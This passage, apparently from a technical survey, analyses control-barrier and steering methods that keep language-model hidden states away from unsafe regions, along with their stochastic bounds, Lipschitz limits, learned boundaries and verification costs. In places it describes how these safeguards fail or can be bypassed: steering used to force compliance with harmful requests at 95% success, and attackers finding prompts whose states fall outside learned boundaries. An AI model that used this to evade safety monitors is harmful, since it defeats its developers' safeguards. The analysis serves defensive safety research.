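| Trials that crossed the boundary, disturbance of 0.10 | 55% | 18% |
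| Trials that crossed the boundary, disturbance of 0.20 | 78% | 65% |

The margin filter kept the last token much further from the boundary, but it needed inputs about 56 times as large. The comparison also favours the margin filter, because the barrier filter had no margin to keep. An engineer could give the barrier filter a stricter threshold, for example by using $b - 0.1$ as the barrier. The simulation didn't test this, so it doesn't show that the Lyapunov function is better than a lower limit on the toxicity score.

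The 1.3% is two of the 150 trials, but according to the theorem there should have been none. Singh and colleagues suspect that the simulation's time steps are the cause, because the theorem assumes a controller that updates continuously, and the constraint changes very steeply near the margin. They haven't yet repeated the trials with shorter steps.

Loss of control authority could be another cause. Singh and colleagues checked the simulated weights with the determinant from the earlier proof, but a nonzero determinant doesn't ensure that $\psi$ is surjective. Suppose again that attention weighs both tokens equally and averages their vectors. The determinant is then never zero. When the two tokens are at right angles, however, moving the first along the circle changes the pull on the last only towards or away from the centre, and the normalisation removes that part, so the controller can't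 immediately change the last token's speed. Whatever the weights, a circle has at least two such positions of the first token for each position of the last, one where its push is greatest in one direction and one where it is greatest in the other. Near these positions the filter has to apply huge inputs, which would fit the high average in the table. The published results don't include where in the circle the two breaches happened, so either explanation is possible, or both.

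Under a disturbance of 0.10, the margin filter breached its margin in 42% of trials. Singh and colleagues ran the filter without the extra term for disturbances, and the budget covers only disturbances up to its limit, so this result doesn't contradict the theorem. They acknowledge that the simulation doesn't confirm the budget.

### Stability of an average error

Another control result for language models also follows the hidden state through the layers, but concerns stability. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, adapt the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative), which is common in industry. At layer $k$, the error $e_k$ is the average hidden state over examples with a desired property minus the average over examples without it. The method, PID Steering, computes the steering vector as

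$$u_k = K_p e_k + K_i \sum_{j<k} e_j + K_d (e_k - e_{k-1}).$$

Ordinary steering with a difference of averages uses only the proportional part, $K_p e_k$. To analyse the other parts, Nguyen and colleagues approximate each layer by a linear map $A_k$, which gives

$$e_{k+1} = A_k(e_k - u_k) + w_k.$$

The disturbance $w_k$ arises because examples differ. In one dimension, with $A = 1$, $K_p = 0.5$ and a constant disturbance of 0.1, proportional steering leaves the error at 0.2 no matter how many layers follow. With an integral gain of $K_i = 0.2$, the sum of past errors builds up until it cancels the disturbance, and the error goes to zero. However, the error can overshoot and change sign on the way. The derivative term is meant to reduce this overshoot.

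The paper's theorems concern input-to-state stability, which means that the error stays bounded if the disturbances are bounded, and the effect of the starting error fades. For the proportional-integral controller, the stated condition is $q + MK_i < 1$, where $M$ bounds the size of $A$ and $q$ bounds the size of $A(1 - K_p)$. The proof contains a sign error, and the condition isn't sufficient. With $A = -1$ and the same gains as before, the condition holds ($0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7$), but the integral part pushes in the wrong direction and the error grows without limit. Since layers add an update to the vector they receive, $A$ is probably positive along most directions that matter, and Nguyen and colleagues report that it was not negative along the direction of the initial error. The conclusion may therefore hold in practice, but it needs an extra assumption about the sign of $A$.

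Even a correct stability theorem would not guarantee that any particular state stays safe. The error is an average over examples, so errors of 3 on one prompt and $-3$ on another cancel out. PID Steering sets no boundary that a state must not cross, and it steers toward whatever target it is given. Nguyen and colleagues also used it to make models comply with harmful requests, with a 95% success rate on Llama-3.1-8B.

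When used against toxicity, the method reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.2% to 0.5% on Gemma-2-2B and from 5.8% to 0.7% on Llama-3-8B. A comparable method without the integral and derivative parts reduced it to 0.7% and 1.2%, respectively. Results varied by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points between runs, so the advantage over that method is uncertain, but the reduction compared with no steering is clear.

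*Mean-field Token Steering* (Haider, Eldesoukey and colleagues, 2026) again models tokens as points on a sphere. Its controller acts on every token and moves their distribution to a specified one by the last layer, with the least total effort. The theory assumes infinitely many tokens. It allows the weights to vary continuously with depth, whereas several earlier papers assumed that the weights were the same at every layer or had a special structure. The numerical tests use a circle and an ordinary sphere. The guarantee suits language models in that it applies at the final layer, which determines the next word. But it covers only the distribution of all the tokens, and the next word depends on the last token alone.

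## Does the guarantee survive sampled tokens, finite steps and limited smoothness?

The continuous-time theorems require a controller that acts at every moment, but a language model's hidden state jumps from token to token. In the earlier example, with $\dot x = u$, $b = 1 - x^2$ and $\alpha = 1$, an input of 0.75 meets the barrier condition at $x = 0.5$. If the controller holds that input for one unit of time, the state moves to 1.25, which is outside the safe set.

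### What a finite step adds

The barrier condition limits the slope of $b$ at the start of a step. Over a step $s$, the change in $b$ also includes a remainder $R$:

$$b(x+s) = b(x) + \nabla b(x)\cdot s + R.$$

In the example, the three terms are $0.75$, $-0.75$ and $-0.5625$. The slope term alone would have brought $b$ to exactly zero, so the whole violation comes from the remainder.

If the gradient of $b$ changes by at most $c$ per unit of distance, the remainder is never below $-\tfrac{c}{2}\|s\|^2$. For a controller that holds the input $u$ for a time $\tau$, the barrier condition then gives

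$$b(x+\tau u) \ge (1-\alpha\tau)\,b(x) - \tfrac{c}{2}\,\tau^2\|u\|^2.$$

The last term shrinks with the square of $\tau$. Halving the step length doubles the number of steps but cuts each remainder to about a quarter, so the total error approaches zero as the steps get shorter. The table shows $b$ after one unit of time, starting from $x = 0.5$, if the controller always applies the largest input that the continuous condition allows.

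| Length of each step | $b$ at the end |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Continuous control | 0.28 |

In the case shown in the first row, an engineer can run the controller more often, but a language model's tokens can't be divided into smaller steps. Its layers can't be either, so the theorems that treat depth as time have the same problem.

A flat barrier has no remainder, because its gradient is the same everywhere. With a curved barrier, the remainder matters most near the boundary, where $b$ is small and even a small error can make it negative. In two dimensions, let $b = 1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$ and start on the boundary at $(1, 0)$. A step of $(0, 0.1)$ is tangent to the boundary and meets the continuous condition, but it ends at $(1, 0.1)$, where $b = -0.01$. BarrierSteer's theorem assumes continuously differentiable barriers, and that assumption alone gives no value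 for $c$.

### A condition on the next state

The remedy is to put the condition on the next state itself. Let $F(x, u)$ be the state that follows $x$ when the controller applies $u$. A discrete-time barrier condition, as Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, state it, is

$$b(F(x,u)) \ge \rho\, b(x), \qquad 0 \le \rho \le 1.$$

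Applying the condition $k$ times gives $b(x_k) \ge \rho^k b(x_0)$, so a state that starts in the safe set stays there. The proof uses no derivatives and holds for steps of any size. With $\rho = 0$, the condition requires only that the next state is safe.

For $F(x, u) = x + u$ and $b = 1 - x^2$, that version allows inputs up to 0.5 at $x = 0.5$. The continuous theorem gives a stronger guarantee, that $b$ keeps at least 37% of its value over one unit of time. Guaranteeing the same for a single jump requires $\rho = 0.37$, which limits the input to at most 0.35, less than half of the 0.75 that the continuous condition allows.

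This condition is harder to compute with because it is no longer linear in $u$. For example, if $b = x^2 - 1$, the states between $-1$ and $1$ are unsafe. Starting from $-1.5$ with $\rho = 0$, the controller may move right by at most 0.5 or by at least 2.5, since any move in between lands in the unsafe region. The short formula for the closest allowed input no longer applies, and an incremental search can settle on the wrong side of the gap. Cosner and colleagues note that engineers often assume $b(F(x,u))$ is concave in $u$ (it curves only downwards), which rules out such gaps, but nothing in the training of a neural-network barrier makes concavity likely.

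Computing the correction also requires knowing $F$. If the controller edits a hidden state after the layer has computed it, $F$ is simple, because the edited state is the old state plus the correction. LiSeCo's projection therefore satisfies the discrete condition with $\rho = 0$. But choosing a correction now that also keeps the next token's state safe requires predicting what the rest of the network and the sampler will do.

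### Why the next state is hard to predict

Let $C_t$ stand for all the states that the model has stored for the text so far, at every layer and position, and let $v$ be the next token. The hidden state for that token at a fixed layer is

$$h_{t+1} = G(C_t, v), \qquad v \sim p(\,\cdot \mid C_t).$$

The latest hidden state $h_t$ is only a small part of $C_t$. Two conversations could have the same $h_t$ at layer 20 and still continue differently, because attention reads different stored states. $F$ therefore can't be a function of $h_t$ alone, and a state that contains enough information is enormous and grows with every token. BarrierSteer uses two successive states at one layer, which is too little information to compute the next state.

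The token $v$ causes a different problem, because a small correction can change which token is picked. Suppose "Sorry" has a score of 2.00, "Certainly" has a score of 1.99, and the program always picks the highest. A correction that lowers the first score by 0.01 and raises the second by 0.01 makes it pick "Certainly" instead. If the two possible next hidden states are 5 units apart, a correction of length 0.001 can change the next state by 5 units, and so can a much smaller correction if the scores are closer to a tie. Tran and colleagues' proof assumes that the state's evolution over one step is locally Lipschitz, but no Lipschitz constant holds around such a tie.

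Random sampling changes this in a helpful way. A tiny correction can still switch the token in a particular run, but the probabilities move smoothly. If no score changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the softmax formula implies that no token's probability changes by more than a factor of $e^{2\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a token with a 1% chance can rise to at most 1.02%. The average barrier value over all possible next tokens,

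$$\mathbb{E}[b(h_{t+1})] = \sum_v p(v \mid C_t)\; b(G(C_t, v)),$$

therefore changes smoothly too, if $G$ does so for each token. This makes a condition on the average more natural for a language model than a condition on every outcome.

### A bound on the chance of leaving

Cosner and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for systems with random disturbances. They assume that $b$ has an upper limit $M$ and that at every state

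$$\mathbb{E}[b(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k] \ge \rho\, b(x_k), \qquad 0 < \rho < 1.$$

In the simplest case, the chance that $b$ falls below zero at any time in $N$ steps is then at most

$$1 - \frac{b(x_0)}{M}\,\rho^N.$$

There is a short proof by induction. The claim is that, from a safe state $x$, the chance of staying safe for $N$ more steps is at least $\rho^N b(x)/M$. For $N = 0$ that chance is 1, and $b(x)/M$ is never above 1. If the claim holds for $N$ steps, average it over the possible next states $x'$, counting the unsafe ones as zero:

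$$P(\text{safe for } N+1 \text{ steps}) \ge \frac{\rho^N}{M}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(b(x'), 0)\big] \ge \frac{\rho^N}{M}\,\mathbb{E}[b(x')] \ge \frac{\rho^{N+1}\, b(x)}{M}.$$

Cosner and colleagues instead use Ville's inequality for their general version. It limits the chance that a non-negative quantity ever exceeds a given level if the quantity does not rise on average.

Suppose a 500-token reply starts at the barrier's maximum and $\rho = 0.999$, so on average the barrier keeps at least 99.9% of its value from one token to the next. The chance of leaving the safe set is then at most $1 - 0.999^{500}$, or about 39%. The table gives other cases, all starting at the maximum.

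| $\rho$ | 50 tokens | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 39% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.999 | 5% | 39% | 86% |
| 0.9999 | 0.5% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.99999 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2% |

To bring the bound down to 1% for 500 tokens, $\rho$ would have to be about 0.99998. A reply that begins at half the maximum still gets a bound of at least 50%, however close $\rho$ is to 1.

The general theorem allows for an error $\delta$ in the condition, whose right-hand side becomes $\rho\, b(x_k) + \delta$. It also covers deeper violations, where $b$ falls below $-\gamma$ instead of zero. If $\delta \ge -\gamma(1-\rho)$, the bound is

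$$1 - \frac{b(x_0)+\gamma}{M+\gamma}\left(\frac{M\rho + \gamma + \delta}{M+\gamma}\right)^{N}.$$

In the 500-token example, the chance of the barrier value falling to $-M$ is at most 22% if $\delta = 0$. But if the average barrier value can fall short of the condition by a thousandth of $M$ per token, the bound on the chance of leaving the safe set rises from 39% to 79%, using a companion formula for larger errors.

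In simulations with normally distributed noise, Cosner and colleagues found that the bound was often far above the actual rate of violations. But no better bound follows from the same assumptions. For example, a system's barrier value could stay at its maximum with probability 0.999 at each step and otherwise drop to just below zero. Such a system meets the condition, apart from an arbitrarily small shortfall, and leaves the safe set within 500 steps 39% of the time. A robot that gets many small pushes rarely behaves like this, but a chatbot that usually refuses and occasionally opens with "Certainly" may come closer.

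### Could the theorem apply to a language model?

The theorem assumes independent disturbances that all come from the same distribution. Sampled tokens violate this assumption because each token's probabilities depend on the text before it. In the simplest case, the induction still works as long as the average condition holds at every token, given everything that came before.

The condition is hard to prove. At the barrier's maximum, where $b$ can't rise any further, $\rho = 0.999$ implies that the chance of jumping straight to an unsafe state is at most 0.1%. The engineer would therefore have to know in advance that such jumps are very rare, which is most of what the theorem was supposed to prove.

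A program could calculate the average directly, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens it would have to compute 100,000 possible next states for each token it writes. If it restricted the sampler to the ten most likely tokens, it would have to compute only ten. It could then discard the tokens that lead to unsafe states. As long as one safe candidate is left, the next state is certain to be safe, with no need for a probability bound.

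A cheaper shortcut is to apply the barrier to the average next state, instead of averaging the barrier over the possible next states. This can go badly wrong. With $b = 1 - x^2$, suppose that one token leads to $x = -1.2$ and another to $x = 1.2$, with equal probability. The average state is 0, where $b = 1$, but both real outcomes have $b = -0.44$. For concave barriers, Cosner and colleagues correct for this with a margin of

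$$\frac{\lambda}{2} \times (\text{total variance of the disturbance}),$$

where $\lambda$ bounds the curvature of $b$. Here $\lambda = 2$ and the variance is 1.44, so the margin is 1.44, exactly the difference between 1 and $-0.44$.

They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot walking along a path one metre wide. In 50 trials per controller, the version with the margin strayed from the path less often and less far than an ordinary discrete-time filter. They estimated the disturbances from 15 minutes of simulated walking. A developer could similarly estimate the sampler's effect from ordinary conversations, but an attacker would look for prompts on which the estimate is wrong.

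### Smooth barriers and smooth models

A barrier is smooth if its gradient changes slowly, which keeps the remainder in the first formula small. Engineers choose the barrier, so they can make it smooth by building the classifier from smooth functions or using a smooth copy of it, as Singh and colleagues propose.

The language model's own smoothness is another matter, and developers can't choose it after training. It concerns how strongly later states react to a change in an earlier one. Even a perfectly flat barrier at the last layer gives little protection if a small correction at layer 20 can send the last layer's state almost anywhere. The usual measure is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest $K$ for which

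$$\|f(x) - f(y)\| \le K\,\|x - y\|$$

for all inputs $x$ and $y$.

For the standard form of attention, no such $K$ exists if the inputs can be arbitrarily large. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove this, and the idea is visible with single numbers instead of vectors. Attention outputs a weighted average of the values at all positions. The current position holds $x$, and a position that holds $x_j$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{x x_j}$. Let there be two other positions, with values $R$ and $-R$. At $x = 0$ all three weights are equal and the output is 0. If $x$ rises slightly, weight shifts towards $R$, and it shifts faster when $R$ is larger. The slope of the output at $x = 0$ is

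$$\frac13 + \frac{2R^2}{3},$$

which is 1 for $R = 1$, 67 for $R = 10$ and 6,667 for $R = 100$. With $R = 10$, raising $x$ from 0 to 0.1 moves the output from 0 to about 5.8.

In a real transformer the values can't grow without limit. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, point out that both common designs normalise the vectors before attention uses them, so every input stays within some radius $R$ that depends only on the trained weights. Within that radius a Lipschitz constant does exist, and for a text of $n$ tokens they show that

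$$K \le C\sqrt{n},$$

where $C$ depends on the weights and on $R$, and distances cover all positions together. A similar bound holds when tokens can attend only to earlier ones, as in chatbots. For very long texts another bound takes over, which doesn't depend on $n$ but grows with the radius like $R^2 e^{aR^2}$. If $a$ were 1, tripling the radius from 1 to 3 would raise this expression from about 3 to about 73,000. Castin and colleagues prove that no much better bound of this type is possible.

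They also measured the local Lipschitz constant of attention in BERT and GPT-2, two early transformers. On real text of length $n$, it grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$, so a text 100 times as long made attention about three times as sensitive. On inputs designed to be difficult, it grew like $\sqrt{n}$, so the same increase in length made attention ten times as sensitive. They fed these inputs directly into the attention layer, and a written prompt might not be able to produce them. Even so, a safety margin estimated from ordinary text could be too small.

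Normalisation can magnify small changes to very short vectors because it divides each vector by its length. For example, moving a vector from $(0.01, 0)$ to $(0, 0.01)$ turns the normalised vector by 90 degrees. Programs usually add a small constant before dividing, which limits this effect. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) gives a bound for a whole layer, including normalisation, attention and feed-forward blocks. The bound depends on the layer's weights, so it need not get worse from one layer to the next.

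Bounds for separate layers multiply, however. If each of the 12 layers after layer 20 had a constant of 2, the constant for all of them together could be as high as $2^{12}$, or 4,096. Under this bound, a correction of length 0.1 at layer 20 could move the final state by up to 410. With a constant of 1.1 per layer, the bound would be only about 3. Research on simpler networks has found such products to be much larger than the true constant, so the real effect is probably far smaller than 410, but a proof has to use the bound.

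Kim and colleagues propose a different form of attention that is Lipschitz even for unbounded inputs. It weights positions by how close their vectors are, so a very distant value gets almost no weight and can't move the output far. This would help someone designing a new model with guarantees in mind, but it doesn't help with existing models. Even in a new model, the bound wouldn't cover token sampling.

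### How close are the layers to linear?

Lipschitz bounds cover the worst case, and a layer may behave much better on the states it normally receives. In 2026, Skifstad, Yang and Chou reported evidence for this in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*. They computed each layer's Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that describes how a small change in the last token's state affects that token's state one layer later. An exactly linear layer would have the same Jacobian for every prompt.

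A test on Gemma-2-2B used 50 prompts, computed one Jacobian per prompt at each layer, and scored the similarity of every pair from 0 to 1. The similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle ones. When all the prompts concerned the same concept, it was about 0.5 in the middle layers. Similar patterns were reported for Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B.

These scores are less reassuring than they look, because the formula compares only the directions in which the layers' outputs change most, and the strength of those changes. It leaves out which change in the input causes them. Take two possible Jacobians:

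$$\begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 10 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The formula gives them a similarity of 1, but a steering vector of $(1, 0)$ produces a change of $(10, 0)$ under the first and $(0, 1)$ under the second. Real layers add an update to the state they receive, which probably keeps their Jacobians from differing this much, though we can't confirm this from the score.

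A second experiment tests the linear approximation more directly. Skifstad and colleagues assume that the approximation error at each layer is at most $\tfrac12 L\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the actual state and a reference state, and they estimate $L$ from sampled runs. From this they calculate how far a steered state can deviate from its intended path through the layers. In ten runs on Gemma-2-2B, the actual deviation stayed below the calculated limit at every layer.

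The deviations in the experiment are the distances that arose between the path for a randomly chosen prompt and the reference path, so they don't establish a fixed range within which the layers are nearly linear. The error grows with the square of the distance. If $L = 0.1$, a deviation of 1 gives an error of up to 0.05, or 5% of the deviation, while a deviation of 10 gives an error of up to 5, or 50%.

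The value of $L$ is also the largest one Skifstad and colleagues observed, and a larger one may exist. If it came from 100 random samples, a new sample from the same source would exceed it about 1% of the time. This estimate doesn't apply to an attacker's prompts, which come from a different source. When the researchers tested jailbreak prompts, the approximation errors were larger and the calculated limit was looser, but the controller still followed its path about as well as before.

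The linear approximation seems good enough for designing a controller. The method computes its settings once, from a single linear model of each layer, and reuses them for every prompt. It cut the share of toxic continuations on Llama-3-8B from 5.1% to 0.1%. A simpler controller with the same kind of target but no model of the layers reached 0.7%, though it did better than the method at weaker settings.

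This analysis follows one token through the layers and ignores how that token affects the next one. Skifstad and colleagues suggest treating the sampler's choice as a disturbance. A worst-case limit would then have to allow for the largest jump that any token could cause, and the similarity of the Jacobians does not bound that jump.

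## Can a learned boundary be shown to match what people mean by unsafe?

If a boundary is in the wrong place, a hidden state can stay on the safe side while the text becomes harmful. An engineer can say exactly which states of a car are unsafe, because a collision is easy to define, but nobody can write down which vectors of 4,096 numbers lead to a recipe for poison. The boundary therefore has to be learned from labelled examples, and its accuracy depends on who labels them, how many there are, and how closely later conversations resemble them.

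### One verdict for a whole reply

Tran and colleagues trained BarrierSteer's main barriers on HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 kinds of harmful request, called behaviours. They used 320 for training and kept 80 for the final tests. Each model answered prompts produced by nine attack methods, which ranged from simply asking to automated searches for effective strings. A separate language model, with 13 billion parameters, then labelled each complete reply safe or unsafe, and every hidden state recorded at layer 20 during that reply got the same label. The 320 training behaviours gave about 2.75 million labelled states for each model.

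| Model | Unsafe states | All states | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 668,665 | 2,752,512 | 24% |
| Llama2-7B | 100,035 | 2,752,512 | 4% |
| Ministral-8B | 1,485,932 | 2,752,512 | 54% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 412,082 | 2,752,102 | 15% |

The 2.75 million labels probably come from about 6,700 verdicts, one per reply. If each model wrote 21 replies for each of the 320 behaviours, each reply supplied 512 states and training used 80% of the states, the total would be $320 \times 21 \times 512 \times 0.8 = 2{,}752{,}512$, exactly the published figure. One missing reply would explain why Qwen2-1.5B has 410 fewer labels.

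Those verdicts aren't independent either, since many replies answer the same request. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for grouped data. If any two examples in a group have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ examples in groups of $m$ are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones for estimating an average. With 320 groups of about 8,600 states and a correlation of only 0.1, the 2.75 million states are worth about 3,200. The value 0.1 is a guess, but a higher one would make the number smaller still.

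Labeling the harmless opening words of a harmful reply "unsafe" may be justified. Tran and colleagues point out that a hidden state contains information about the prompt and the text so far, not only about the current word. The state behind "Sure, here is" may therefore already indicate that the reply will be harmful. The label is then a prediction, which the training loss treats as a definite yes or no even though it is uncertain.

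Take a single barrier and a group of states that it can't tell apart, and let a share $p$ of them come from unsafe replies. For a barrier value $b$ between $-\varepsilon$ and 0, the average loss is

$$(1-p)(-b) + \lambda p\,(b + \varepsilon).$$

This is linear in $b$, with slope $\lambda p - (1-p)$. If the slope is positive, the loss is lowest at $b = -\varepsilon$, which counts as unsafe. If it is negative, the loss is lowest at $b = 0$, which counts as safe. The classification therefore switches at $p = 1/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$, a barrier with the lowest possible loss classifies these states as safe even if 40% of them come from harmful replies. With $\lambda = 4$, it classifies them as unsafe once more than 20% do.

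Every HarmBench prompt is a harmful request, so the safe examples are mostly refusals and failed attempts rather than ordinary conversation. The barrier may therefore have learned to tell refusing from complying rather than harmless subjects from dangerous ones. It also learns the judge's mistakes. If the judge misses harmful recipes written as poems, they count as safe both in training and in the final tests, which the same judge scores.

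In SaP, Chen and colleagues avoid inherited labels by training only on the hidden state at the last token of a text, but they apply the constraints at every token the model generates.

### When examples are enough for a proof

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, give conditions under which a barrier learned from examples is provably valid. They assume engineers know the system's equation and have recordings of an expert, such as a human driver, keeping the system safe. They draw a small ball around each recorded state and call the region covered by the balls $D$. Every point of $D$ must be safe. They surround $D$ with a thin shell where the barrier must be negative, so the learned safe set can't extend beyond the region the expert visited.

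No computer can check every point in the shell, but it can check a sample and use a Lipschitz constant to fill the gaps. Suppose that every point in the shell is within a distance $r$ of some sample, that $b \le -\gamma$ at every sample, and that $b$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. For any point $x$ in the shell with nearest sample $x_i$,

$$b(x) \le b(x_i) + L\,\|x - x_i\| \le -\gamma + Lr.$$

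This is negative if $r < \gamma/L$. The same argument, with a separate margin for each condition, shows that $b$ is positive around the safe samples and that the barrier inequality holds between the recorded states. If all three conditions hold, the learned function is a control barrier function on $D$. *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (2021) uses the same argument for controllers that have only an estimate of the state.

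Robey and colleagues checked every condition on a system with two state variables. In the shell, each point was within 0.033 of a sample and the margin was 0.3, so the Lipschitz constant had to stay below 9. For the barrier inequality, each point was within 0.017 of a sample and the margin was only 0.01, so the Lipschitz constant of the expression in that inequality could be at most 0.6.

These requirements can conflict. If a safe sample with $b = 0.1$ lies 0.05 from an unsafe one with $b = -0.3$, the Lipschitz constant must be at least 8. Robey and colleagues therefore don't require a positive value at recorded states near the edge, which leaves a buffer where $b$ can fall gradually. For text, some important cases might have to stay outside this buffer. Two requests can differ by one word and need opposite answers. If their hidden states are close together, the barrier must be steep between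 them and the samples must be dense.

BarrierSteer isn't trained to meet these conditions. Its loss for a safe state is zero once $b$ reaches zero, so a safe example may have no margin, and the argument then certifies nothing around it. The methods differ even more on unfamiliar states. The shell treats everything just outside the demonstrated region as unsafe, while BarrierSteer's loss has no term for states unlike its examples, so the barrier can take either sign there. With the shell rule, a chatbot would steer away from every kind of conversation missing from the training data.

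Even with dense samples, one would also have to assume that the correct label stays the same within a distance $r$ of each labelled state. One can check this in the two-variable example, because the safe set is known in advance (both variables must be at most 1). For hidden states, the assumption is about what texts mean, and no calculation on $b$ can confirm it.

### The cost of coverage

A ball of radius $r$ in $d$ dimensions has $r^d$ times the volume of a ball of radius 1. To cover the larger ball, $n$ small ones need at least its total volume, so

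$$n\,r^d \ge 1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n \ge \left(\frac{1}{r}\right)^{d}.$$

Qwen2-1.5B's hidden states have 1,536 dimensions. Covering the unit ball at radius 0.5 therefore takes at least $2^{1536}$ samples, a number with 463 digits. One can also turn the formula around and ask what radius a given number of samples could achieve if someone placed them perfectly:

| Dimensions | Smallest radius with 2.75 million states | Smallest radius with 6,720 replies |
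|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0006 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| 50 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| 1,536 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The last column counts each reply as one point, which is closer to the amount of independent information. A single point at the centre covers the whole ball at radius 1, so 2.75 million examples in 1,536 dimensions are barely better than one. Real samples cluster, so they cover the ball less well than the table shows.

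Robey and colleagues report the same exponential growth and call it "undesirable", but they argue that an expert's recordings concentrate on the part of the space where the system operates. That is reasonable for a car, since a good driver never puts the car in most of its possible states. It is less convincing for a chatbot under attack, because attackers look for prompts that produce states unlike the recorded ones.

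Such dense coverage is necessary only for this kind of proof about every state in a region. Methods such as conformal calibration can bound the average error rate on texts like the calibration examples, using far fewer examples.

### Are hidden states simpler than their size suggests?

A hidden state has 1,536 coordinates, but hidden states may vary in fewer independent ways. If they stayed close to a ten-dimensional surface, the row for ten dimensions would roughly apply. A radius of 0.23 is still coarse but could be enough for a barrier with a small Lipschitz constant and a large margin.

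Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for a simple structure in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*. They start from SaP's flat constraints but train a separate classifier for each of 14 harm categories in BeaverTails, a labelled collection of questions and answers. A sparse autoencoder first converts each hidden state into 16,384 features, most of them zero, which it can use to approximately reconstruct the state. A clustering program then groups the unsafe examples and suggests how many flat boundaries to use and where to start them.

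On Qwen3.5-9B, two boundaries were enough for 12 of the 13 categories with results, and accuracy ranged from 95% to 99%. On the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, the best number of boundaries ranged from 5 to 25 with random starting positions.

This result should be treated with some caution. The score used to choose the number of clusters is undefined for a single cluster, so two was the lowest possible choice. On Qwen2-1.5B, using fewer boundaries sometimes reduced accuracy. For child abuse, it fell from 93% with five randomly started boundaries to 83% with two. The larger model had no runs with random starts, so the results don't show how much the autoencoder helped there.

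Even if two boundaries are enough, the hidden states may occupy more than two dimensions. For example, points can fill a 1,536-dimensional ball while a single number determines which side of a flat boundary each one is on. If harm depended on only two numbers, samples would still have to cover only those two dimensions, which would help a great deal. The classifiers' remaining errors suggest that other features matter too, unless wrong labels caused the errors.

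Uehara and colleagues also tried cone-shaped boundaries, which enclose unsafe states that spread out from a common point. The best version averaged 96.7% accuracy on Qwen3.5-9B, and the flat boundaries averaged 97.0% over the 13 categories. They fit the data about equally well but can disagree far from it. Suppose a flat boundary classifies every point with $x > 1$ as unsafe, and a cone opens to the right from $(1, 0)$ at 45 degrees on each side. Both classify $(3, 0)$ as unsafe, but only the flat boundary classifies $(2, 3)$ as unsafe. If the test data contain no points like $(2, 3)$, accuracy can't show which shape is right.

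BarrierSteer's experiments suggest that flat boundaries are not ideal in the original hidden states. Tran and colleagues also trained linear barriers for their experiment with 14 merged barriers, which used prompts from the WildGuardMix dataset. On Qwen2-1.5B, neural-network barriers reduced the share of harmful replies from 22.8% to 0.9%, while linear ones reduced it to 2.9%. Curved barriers also give different corrections, so better classification may not be the only reason for the gap.

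### What a verifier can check

Formal verification is another way to prove something about every state. A program computes bounds on the barrier over a whole region instead of testing sample points. Suppose it has to prove that $x^2 - x + 0.3 \ge 0$ for every $x$ between 0 and 1. Over the whole interval, $x^2$ is at least 0 and $-x$ is at least $-1$, so the sum is at least $-0.7$, which is too low to prove the claim. If the program splits the interval into ten equal pieces and bounds each one separately, the lowest bound rises to $-0.05$. With twenty pieces, it rises to 0, which completes the proof. If a problem in ten dimensions needed twenty pieces along each dimension, the program would have to check about ten trillion pieces.

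Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, use tighter bounds. They divide the space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three). On each simplex, their program bounds the barrier, its gradient and the system's equations above and below with linear functions, then combines these bounds into a linear version of the barrier condition. If the linear version holds, the exact condition does too. If the program can prove neither the condition nor its violation, it splits the simplex across its longest edge and tries again.

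This method was much faster than an established logic solver. On one network with two layers of 64 neurons, it took 1.7 seconds, while the solver took 635. On a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, it took 145 seconds, and the solver ran out of time. Another benchmark, also with two layers of 64 neurons, needed over three million regions and 36 minutes. The largest network in these tests had roughly 66,000 parameters. Each of BarrierSteer's barriers on Qwen2-1.5B has 5.9 million parameters and 1,536 inputs.

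*Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) tested its verifier on small artificial networks and found that the computation required grew exponentially with the input dimension. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) build the bounds into the training loss, so that a loss of zero proves the certificate is valid. They report that this scales well with dimension.

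Much larger systems can be certified if they have a special structure. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) certifies a traffic model with 1,000 state variables and a network of oscillators with 13,659, which is more than the hidden state of many language models has. The method requires a monotone system, meaning that raising any part of the present state never lowers any part of the next one. It also requires that an unsafe state stays unsafe when any of its parts rises. Traffic can meet both conditions, since more cars now means at least as many later, and adding cars to a jam doesn't clear it. Checking one bad case then also covers every milder one, so the program needs only a limited number of checks near the boundary.

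There is no reason to expect a transformer to have this structure. Attention and feed-forward weights can be positive or negative, so raising one component of a hidden state can lower others later on. Normalisation can do the same. A larger value in an arbitrary component also does not make a text more dangerous.

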